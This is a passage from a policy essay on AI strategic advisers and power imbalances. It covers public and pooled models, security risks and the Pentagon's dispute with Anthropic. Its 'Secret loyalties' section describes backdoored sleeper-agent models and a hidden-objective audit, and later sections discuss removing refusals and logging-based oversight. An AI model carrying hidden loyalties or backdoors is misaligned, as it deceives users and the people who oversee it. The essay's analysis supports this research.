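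Exposure could do a small state more harm than losing the adviser. In the example above, if the supplier withdrew the adviser in one negotiation out of ten, the small state's average chance would fall only from 20% to about 19%. Suppose instead that the other side read the small state's plans and cut its chance in that negotiation to 5%, which is worse than having no adviser. The adviser would still help on average unless this happened in nearly three-quarters of negotiations. These numbers are invented and depend on the generous assumption that the adviser works like extra staff. If the adviser gave the small state no advantage, any exposure would leave the state worse off than having no adviser.

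The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which a powerful state reads a rival's plans or interrupts its access during one of the few negotiations that matter most, when it has most reason to do so. It may only have to hint that it could. The US gave security reasons for the June order, and nothing suggests that it used the order to win concessions from other governments, but any country in a trade dispute with the US now knows that Washington could use such an order that way. The danger is greater if a ministry has stopped hiring experts because the adviser seems to do their work, since it then has nobody to fall back on.

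For most weak states, an adviser they might lose access to is still better than none, provided they are careful about what they tell it. A small delegation could use the best closed model to read treaty drafts, scientific reports and other countries' public statements, none of which are secret. It could keep its own fallback positions on an open-weight model that runs on its own machines. The open-weight model would be some months behind, and even a modest one needs hardware and someone to maintain it, which the poorest governments may not have. They could share the cost with their neighbours, as small island states already share negotiators at climate talks. When a ministry is negotiating with the supplier's own government, it should assume that the closed model could be unavailable during the talks, or that the other side could know what it has asked.

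## Public, shared and open advisers as counterweights

Governments can bring good advice to weak institutions without waiting for prices to fall. They could offer everyone a public adviser, guarantee several rival institutions access to frontier models, buy computing power together, or build tools on open-weight models.

### A public option

A public option is an AI service that a public body provides or guarantees to everyone who qualifies. Taxpayers fund it, and an agency, a contractor or an independent corporation like a public broadcaster could run it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares public AI to a public utility that would keep states and citizens from depending entirely on companies' systems.

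A public option mostly closes the gap in availability. The committee's clerk would have an adviser that parliament's security rules already allow, in a language she works in, without buying anything. Anyone who now has only a free chatbot would also get better advice. But the service couldn't search the ministry's private letters, and it would probably have to limit how many scenarios each user can run.

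Existing public forecasting services are much more modest. The British government launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. A year later, The Economist reported that 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, but these were human forecasts, and the public couldn't use the platform. Anyone can read Metaculus' forecasts for free, but the site is unlikely to have a question about a particular clause of a bill.

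The hardest problem for a public adviser is trust. A tenants' association that opposes a ministry's housing plan would have to type its strategy into a service run by the same government, which could read the questions or shape the answers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) accept in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that public AI may be inefficient and prone to capture, but reply that well-governed public institutions have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. GPS is a less reassuring example than it sounds, because until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own.

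Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Governments could instead give people vouchers for the private service of their choice. Vouchers would keep users' questions away from the state and let users leave a bad supplier. But any supplier could still withdraw its model, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

A free adviser also needs someone to use it. Forethought points out that a person inside each organisation has to stake their reputation on adopting such a tool. A committee of five may have no one with the time to take that on.

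### Access as a right

Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version of the public option, called "universal basic agency". Under it, access to AI agents would count as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for things, such as income and basic rights, that people need whatever their goals. Every citizen would then be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better agents or more of them.

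Many countries guarantee criminal defendants a lawyer, though not the best one, because the other side is the state. By the same reasoning, the case for guaranteeing people an AI adviser is strongest when they have to deal with a government or large company that uses one.

A guaranteed minimum may not be enough in politics, though, because a person with a decent adviser can still lose to someone with a better one. Income is different, since a person with a decent income can buy food however rich the neighbours are. Rawls treated political liberties differently from other goods, arguing that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. Universal basic agency falls short of that standard if the rich can still buy much better political advice.

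Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that one person, one vote assumes citizens bring roughly equal mental capacity to a decision, and that this capacity now depends on which model each citizen can run. The first claim is doubtful, since voters have always differed greatly in education and most defenders of equal votes appeal to equal standing, not equal ability. But unequal access to models is a reasonable worry for everything citizens do between elections, such as answering consultations and challenging official decisions.

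A right for individuals wouldn't cover the committee or a small regulator. They would need a law or a contract that names them.

### Guaranteed access for rival institutions

In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose who should have access to each dangerous capability. They would keep military capabilities from spreading widely but have several government bodies oversee them, and they would give hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems. They would share strategic planning capabilities more widely than either, ideally with the public. If public access proved too disruptive, they would still give access to the developer's employees and board, auditors, representatives of every political party, and foreign governments.

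They consider access for a single actor the worst arrangement. Locking a capability away from everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the safeguards, because the first person to do so would be its only user.

The company would keep running the model, while a contract or law would set who may use it and when. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't say who should pay, but computing costs would be small. If ten institutions each ran the $4,800 batch of scenarios every night for a year, they would spend about $17.5 million in total at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, though a company can end such an offer at any time.

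This design closes the quality gap caused by delayed access. It does not address differences in private data or staff, so Congress, for example, would also need its own experts. It fails if the executive chooses the recipients, because the executive can then withdraw access from critics. If only one company provides the guarantee, every institution would also have the same blind spots.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several groups to monitor how people use dangerous capabilities, but an opposition party can't plan freely if its opponents can read the questions it asks its AI adviser. An independent court or inspector could hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of a crime.

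### Pooled computing and models

Few institutions can afford to train a large model alone, or even to run one for many users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies computing power as the layer of AI where shared ownership falls furthest short of its promise. It cites two public attempts to change this, the US National AI Research Resource and the EU's network of AI Factories.

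The American plan would give researchers computing power and data through a single portal. In 2023, a government task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024.

The European network belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states jointly buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU puts the investment in AI Factories at €2.6 billion, for 19 sites in 16 countries. The sites offer free computing and support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. In a January presentation on the programme, Axner (2026) counted 30,324 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) across EuroHPC's working machines, with another 27,104 on the way. The working machines had served 2,334 projects since December 2021.

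That is a lot of computing for research, but it isn't an advisory service. A start-up can apply for time to train a model, but the committee's clerk needs a forecast by Thursday. In a case study of Poland, the think tank interface found that even start-ups' demand for public computing, though real, only partly matches what is on offer.

In July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). One of the three largest sites alone would have more chips than all the EuroHPC machines in Axner's count, including the planned ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that about €10 billion of the €30 billion total would be public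 money and the rest would come from private investors.

Companies would build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies would buy time on them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can spend at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment on these purchases, and that participating states must spend at least as much as the EU. If both spend 17%, the public pays for about a third of the equipment cost. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

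The gigafactories will also not open soon. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected to select the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months. In November, EuroHPC JU (2026) moved one of the two bid deadlines to February 4, 2027, because some states needed more time to approve their budgets. The first sites may therefore not open until late 2028.

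Even then, Europe would depend on American suppliers. Quartz (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The tender also lets the largest cloud companies be major early customers. Open Future notes that the services these companies sell from the sites may not have to meet the project's sovereignty conditions. European demand may be too small at first to fill the sites, so they could come to depend on revenue from the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

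Pooling can produce models as well as computing time. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is developing fully open models and has more than 10 million processor-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would provide that many hours in about four days. Tan and colleagues call the quality of the consortium's models so far "unremarkable" next to the leading open-weight families, which are months behind the best closed models. They also think Europe split its computing among too many national projects, each building a model for its own language, so none had enough to reach the frontier.

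Some national models are still useful. Sweden's GPT-SW3 specialises in Swedish and other Nordic languages. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is fully open, including its training data. A small parliament might choose such a model to translate or summarise documents, but using one to plan a negotiation would put it at a disadvantage against a ministry using Fable 5.2.

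The best precedent for a pooled adviser may be the joint weather forecasting centre that European states founded in 1975. More than 30 countries now support it, and member states pay in proportion to their national income. No member could easily afford such good forecasts alone. Unlike weather forecasts, however, strategic advice could be used by one member against another, for example when France and Spain negotiate over fish. They could share the machines and the model, but each would have to keep its files and questions private from the other.

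### Open-weight models with open tools

Private companies usually pay to train the strongest open-weight models, and users pay to run them. An institution that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a supplier or share files with one, so open-weight models close part of the gap in availability. They don't give the institution anyone else's private data, though.

Tan and colleagues call a downloaded model's weights "inert" without computing power, software and people to adapt them. They compare AI to a free library so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything. In practice, only people who can pay for the guide benefit.

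Charities and governments can pay for access to AI advisers. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, combines donated computing from several countries to offer public models for free, and it is the main host of one such model, Apertus. But donated computing may run short when demand rises, so a parliament can't rely on it throughout a six-week negotiation.

Public money would probably achieve more by running the best available open-weight model than by training another weak one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. However, a public service that runs an open-weight model depends on the developer to release the next version. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's Llama 4 would be the last of its family, as the company turned to closed models. Existing copies of Llama 4 still work, but they fall further behind newer models every month.

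Open tools may offer even better value, given how much good software improved the bots in the forecasting tournaments. Metaculus already publishes a template that anyone can turn into a forecasting bot. A public body could maintain a version for legislatures that includes a scenario planner and access to past bills. Each parliament could then run it on whichever model it trusted.

Specialised public models can also succeed. LAION, a non-profit group, used public supercomputers to train CLAP, a model that links sounds to text. Users downloaded it 14 million times a month in early 2026, more than twice as often as one of Meta's popular small language models. A small open model for political forecasting might be a more realistic goal than a public rival to Fable.

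### Computing power as a commons

Lovén argues that governments should treat computing power and access to large models as public infrastructure. In his view, AI has made it easy to produce judgements that look competent, such as rankings, reviews and legal opinions. AI therefore competes with the courts, journals and legislatures that used to produce them, and whoever controls the models gains influence over how a society makes decisions. He proposes a federation of public computing cooperatives, following Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

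Lovén thinks a shared model differs from a fishery because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. That is true of the weights, which anyone can copy, but not of the chips, since a chip running a ministry's scenario can't run a committee's at the same time. A cooperative would need a rule about who waits, and he expects the struggle for control to shift to such rules. For example, public computing without open models would give the cooperative's managers power over access, while open models alone would leave that power with whoever owns the chips.

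He goes further and claims that introducing only some of these measures can be worse than introducing none, because powerful actors adapt to the ones in place. This could happen, but he offers no measurements, and researchers have yet to build the test he proposes. His milder point, that the measures should be introduced together, is more convincing. A government that pays for chips could require cooperatives to offer open-weight models on them, and reserve time for small institutions.

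Lovén also has a reservation about his own proposal. He expects the shortage of computing power to ease within about two decades, but thinks that institutions will remain short of "integration capacity", which is how much judgement they can delegate to AI before the people they serve stop accepting their decisions. Even a court with excellent engineers could lose its authority if people believed that a model wrote its rulings. He suggests measuring the limit by offering people a decision made only by humans and counting how many choose it.

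If he is right, no amount of public computing would let a legislature use AI as freely as its rivals do. A company's lobbyists don't need public approval for how they plan, and a president's aides can consult an adviser in private. Legislatures and courts have to explain their decisions openly, so the need for public approval would limit their use of AI sooner. They could reduce the problem by using advisers to find errors and options while people visibly made the choices.

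### A public adviser six months behind

Suppose a public body offers institutions the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind the best closed one, and takes another three months to test and install each new version. The service is then about six months behind what a rich customer can buy. Each institution may run 100 scenarios a month. A run costs $4 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, as in the earlier example, so computing costs up to $4,800 a year per institution, or $24 million for 5,000 institutions.

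Suppose also that the newest commercial adviser, with plenty of inference compute, makes an institution eight times as effective in a contest as it would be without one. If quality doubles every six months, the lag reduces this multiple to four, and the cap might reduce it to three. A tenants' association currently has no adviser, and the committee has an old one that doubles its effectiveness. The ministry has the newest commercial adviser, and an AI company uses an unreleased model three months ahead of that. In the table, the institutions have equally good staff and the contest formula uses r = 1.

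| Institution | Strength before | Strength after | Chance against the ministry before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' association | 1 | 3 | 11% | 27% |
| Committee | 2 | 3 | 20% | 27% |
| Ministry | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| AI company | 11.3 | 11.3 | 59% | 59% |

The association's chance against the company more than doubles, but the company would still win 79% of the time, down from 92%. The company's lead over the ministry doesn't change, because neither of them has any use for the free service.

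The benefit grows if the public body keeps upgrading the service. After another year of doubling every six months, the ministry's strength would be 32, and the association would have a 27% chance with the public adviser, compared with 3% without one. If the public body never upgraded the service after launch, the chance would fall to 9%, which is lower than before the launch. Steady funding for new versions therefore matters more than how strong the first version is.

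These numbers are invented, and real associations are less well staffed than ministries. If AI improves at strategy only as fast as it has at forecasting, the public adviser would be nearly as good as the ministry's, and the association would have close to an even chance against an equally well-staffed ministry. The association could also do worse than before if it followed bad advice, as some struggling businesses did in Kenya.

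### Limits at the top

Reducing the lead itself requires rules for the strongest actors. In the example, shortening the company's lead over its customers from three months to one would cut its chance of beating the ministry from 59% to 53%.

The company could shorten the period when only its staff can use new models by releasing them sooner, but it would then have less time to test them and to let others repair the software weaknesses the models can find. Its staff could instead start using the models later, which would be safer but would slow the company's research and help any rival that didn't wait. A narrower rule would let engineers use an unreleased model but forbid lawyers and lobbyists to use it until customers could. This would burden the company much less, but the rule would be easy to break because engineers can ask political questions too, so inspectors would need to see the logs.

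Giving rival branches of government equal access seems to have fewer drawbacks. A law could require that whenever the executive gets early access to a general-purpose model, a designated office of the legislature gets it on the same day. The main drawback is that more people would handle a model with dangerous skills. But the legislature could use a version with strict safeguards on hacking and biology, as Anthropic's customers do with Fable 5.2, and the political advice would probably be just as good.

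The benefits of limiting how much inference a powerful actor may use would not justify the harms. Extra runs soon stop improving a forecast, so a limit would do little to reduce the actor's political advantage, but it could delay medical research that uses the same machines. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents could constrain innovation, and that forcing companies to share computing power could divert it from large projects that benefit society.

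They also say that a government that acts early doesn't know which inequalities will matter, while one that acts late may find them entrenched. Equal access for the legislature is easier to justify early because it would take little from the executive. In the earlier example, a 42-day head start gave the executive a 54% chance against an equally well-staffed Congress, so equal access would lower that chance by only four percentage points. If AI research sped up as much as in Davidson's scenario, those 42 days would cover roughly a year of progress at the old rate, and the executive's chance would be 81%.

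## Security risks of spreading strategic advice

A law that gave Congress the same adviser as the executive would add users who already answer to voters, but a public service or an open-weight model would also reach people planning a fraud, a campaign of intimidation or a seizure of power. Restricting the best advisers keeps them from such people, but it leaves the power they confer with whoever controls access. Forethought worries that its own forecasting and planning tools could help people hatch plans that benefit themselves at everyone else's expense, yet it thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them.

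### Restrict or spread

Unlike a restriction, a release is often irreversible. A company that starts with 100 trusted users can add a million more next year, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting may also do honest users little harm, because models a few months old forecast nearly as well as new ones. Political defences also take a long time to repair. Engineers can fix software while a company holds back a model that finds its weaknesses, but closing a loophole in an emergency-powers law takes an act of parliament, and sometimes a constitutional amendment.

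The case for spreading advisers is that a restriction would probably limit access to company executives, senior officials and perhaps a head of government, who have the most to gain from an unlawful plan and the best means of carrying it out. If journalists, judges and opposition parties have equally good advisers, they have a better chance of spotting such a plan and working out how to stop it.

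An example with invented numbers shows how both fears can be justified. Suppose ten small groups independently plot against a state that is 50 times as strong as each of them. Under the contest formula with r = 1, each plot has a 2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If only the plotters get an adviser that triples their strength, that 18% rises to 44%. If the state also uses the adviser, the chance falls back to 18%, although cheap advice might tempt more groups to try. Now suppose a head of government faces an equally strong opposition. Exclusive access to the adviser raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and giving the opposition the same adviser brings it back to 50%.

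In this model, wide access is dangerous mainly when the defenders don't use their advisers. That could easily happen, since governments adopt AI slowly. The model assumes that defence benefits as much from advice as attack does, which nobody has tested.

### Help for harmful plans

Most of the evidence about misuse comes from hacking. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, and ran it on cheap, capable open models or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical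 attacker.

This is evidence against both simple policies. Criminals used open models, as supporters of restriction feared, but they also got around the restrictions on closed ones. The finding that AI added no new abilities may not last. A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns about the progress of frontier models.

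The findings may not carry over to strategic advice. A hacker can try one old weakness on 10,000 networks and needs only one careless owner, so speed and persistence help. Someone who wants to take over a government has only one parliament to deal with, and a failed attempt puts everyone on guard. Persistence would help more with small, repeatable abuses, such as pressing hundreds of town councils for planning favours. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile actors more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, and that judgement probably does carry over.

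Strategic misuse is also much harder to recognise. An investigator can usually establish whether a program entered a computer without permission, but no comparable test exists for a plan. If someone asks which legal powers would let a government postpone an election, the user could be a minister who wants to do it, a lawyer who wants to prevent it or a student writing an essay, and the same answer would help all three. Any harm might take years to appear, and people would then disagree about whether it was harm. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that strategic misuse is rare.

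### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use or keep its safeguards in place, since users can train it to stop refusing requests. A developer that shares weights only with selected people may lose control of them too. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

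Secret theft of a model may be more dangerous than a public leak. A government that secretly steals an unreleased model gains nearly exclusive access to it, whereas a leak also gives access to the people the model might be used against. The thief could also be an insider. Forethought's report on coups recommends security that would stop even a company's senior executives from using a version without guardrails.

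The risk of theft grows with the number of organisations that hold the weights. If each has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% for ten organisations and 39% for fifty. This is a good reason for institutions that share a closed model to use it on the developer's servers instead of each holding a copy, although the developer may then be able to read their questions.

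### What a provider can see

Like a small state, the committee risks exposing its fallback positions to its adviser's provider. A hacker or a court could also obtain the questions it asks. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to anyone on the internet. That May, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, even ones that users had deleted.

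A customer can demand a contract that bars the provider from storing anything. But Forethought points out that such contracts, which are common in government, also make it hard for companies to police what governments do with their models. A contract that protects the committee's negotiating position would also protect a minister who asked for help with an unlawful plan.

### False material in an adviser's sources

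An adviser that searches the web can pick up whatever an interested party has put there. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites 33% of the time when asked about them. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims in only about 5% of answers, and that they cited the network mostly when little reliable information was available on the subject.

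That last finding is worrying for political advice. Perhaps three reliable articles cover a particular inspection clause, compared with thousands for a presidential election. A company that opposed the clause could plant a few reports that developers were preparing to leave the country, and the committee's forecaster might treat them as evidence. Lobbyists have always planted stories, but now they can buy the same adviser as their target and test whether a story changes its forecast. They also have more to gain from manipulating an adviser that many institutions share.

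### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty is covertly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent user. Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create one. Its report on coups describes a scenario in which a chief executive has replaced researchers with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, until the army or the government is using one of them.

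Nobody has publicly shown that a commercial model has such a loyalty, but researchers have built simple versions of the problem. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A committee with an ordinary subscription would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

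A strategic adviser that planned slightly less well whenever its maker's interests were at stake would show users no sign of its partiality. Other partiality is much easier to see. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. Users could object because Grok displayed these searches, and xAI changed Grok's instructions.

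### One error shared by everyone

Suppose the ministry, the committee and the regulator each use an adviser with a 5% chance of missing a dangerous loophole. If the three advisers err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 8,000. If all three institutions rely on the same adviser and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in 20.

Buying AI advisers from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. Forethought adds that trusting an adviser too much can do harm, because people then stop checking its answers.

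### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has based a legal argument on the fear of a supplier's influence. It began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

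On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws.

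Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to Anthropic's terms, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and an executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation.

Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on August 27. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has deployed. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on March 4, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.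 She concluded that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 procurement law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

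The rulings disagree more about the facts than about the law. The law in Lin's case refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the appeals judges said they did not dispute her conclusions about that narrower definition. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

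On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

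Both courts are partly right on the technical question. Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it decides how the next one will behave. Its influence therefore works slowly, and a customer can test for it before switching to the new version. Every other supplier has the same influence. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a conservative think tank, argues that a company creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its AI. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated work.

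The executive's power to exclude suppliers also gives it influence over the models they build. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the majority turned a defence against foreign spies into a potentially coercive tool. If Congress buys its adviser from a company that depends on Pentagon contracts, it has to worry about what the executive might ask of that company as well as what the company itself might want.

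### Safeguards and their gatekeepers

Several measures fall between withholding the best advisers and giving everyone access to them. Each lowers some of the risks but gives somebody new control over who gets advice or what kind they get.

Tiered access, which AI companies already use for models with strong hacking skills, lowers the risk of misuse. It also lowers the risk of theft if fewer parties hold the model weights. The company decides who gets access, unless the government can dictate the list of users, as it briefly did in June 2026. Tiers work best for hacking and biology, where a company can check whether someone is a security researcher or runs a laboratory. Even then, it can make mistakes. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. For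 political planning, a company would have to decide whose politics were legitimate, and the power to decide that would be far more dangerous than the power it was trying to limit.

Keeping logs that independent auditors can read lowers the risk that insiders will misuse an adviser unnoticed. But the auditors then control access to the logs, and someone could steal them. Claude Gov has part of such a system. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, which protects the Pentagon's secrets but prevents Anthropic from acting on a warning. It might be better to split the key to a government adviser's logs between a judge and an inspector who answers to the legislature, so that neither could read them alone. Logs won't reveal a secret loyalty unless auditors can also examine the model and its training data.

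A third measure is a rule that models must refuse to help anyone subvert lawful government. Forethought suggests this as a minimum for AI in government, but admits that the line is hard to draw without making models refuse too much. For example, helping an opposition party win a vote of no confidence is ordinary politics, even though it aims to bring down the government. The law can also be unclear in a crisis. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused his orders. A model trained only to obey the head of state would have helped him, while one trained to follow the law would have had to determine within hours whether the declaration was valid.

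At present, the company that develops a model usually decides what it will refuse to do. The September ruling complicates this, because if a supplier creates a risk whenever it trains a model to deny some function, the Pentagon could object to a model that refuses to help with a coup. No court has considered that case. Congress could settle the matter by requiring such refusals, since the supplier would then no longer be imposing its own terms. The requirement would still do little about open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

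Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, lowers the risk that one company's withdrawal, hidden loyalty or mistake will affect all of an institution's advice. It also prevents any single company from controlling access, though the officials who approve suppliers gain influence. However, it makes leaks more likely. If each supplier has a 2% chance of leaking an institution's files in a year, using three raises the chance of a leak to about 6%. An institution could avoid much of this added risk by giving all three the public documents but only one the private files. Leading models also share many errors, so a person should still check important answers even if all three advisers agree.

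For confidential work, an institution can run a model on its own machines, with its technical staff controlling access. This prevents a provider from reading the institution's questions or cutting off its access, but the model can still contain a bias its developer put there, and its answers can still rely on planted false information. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a closed model can offer similar privacy, but few customers have the bargaining power to get those terms. The committee would probably have to use an open-weight model.
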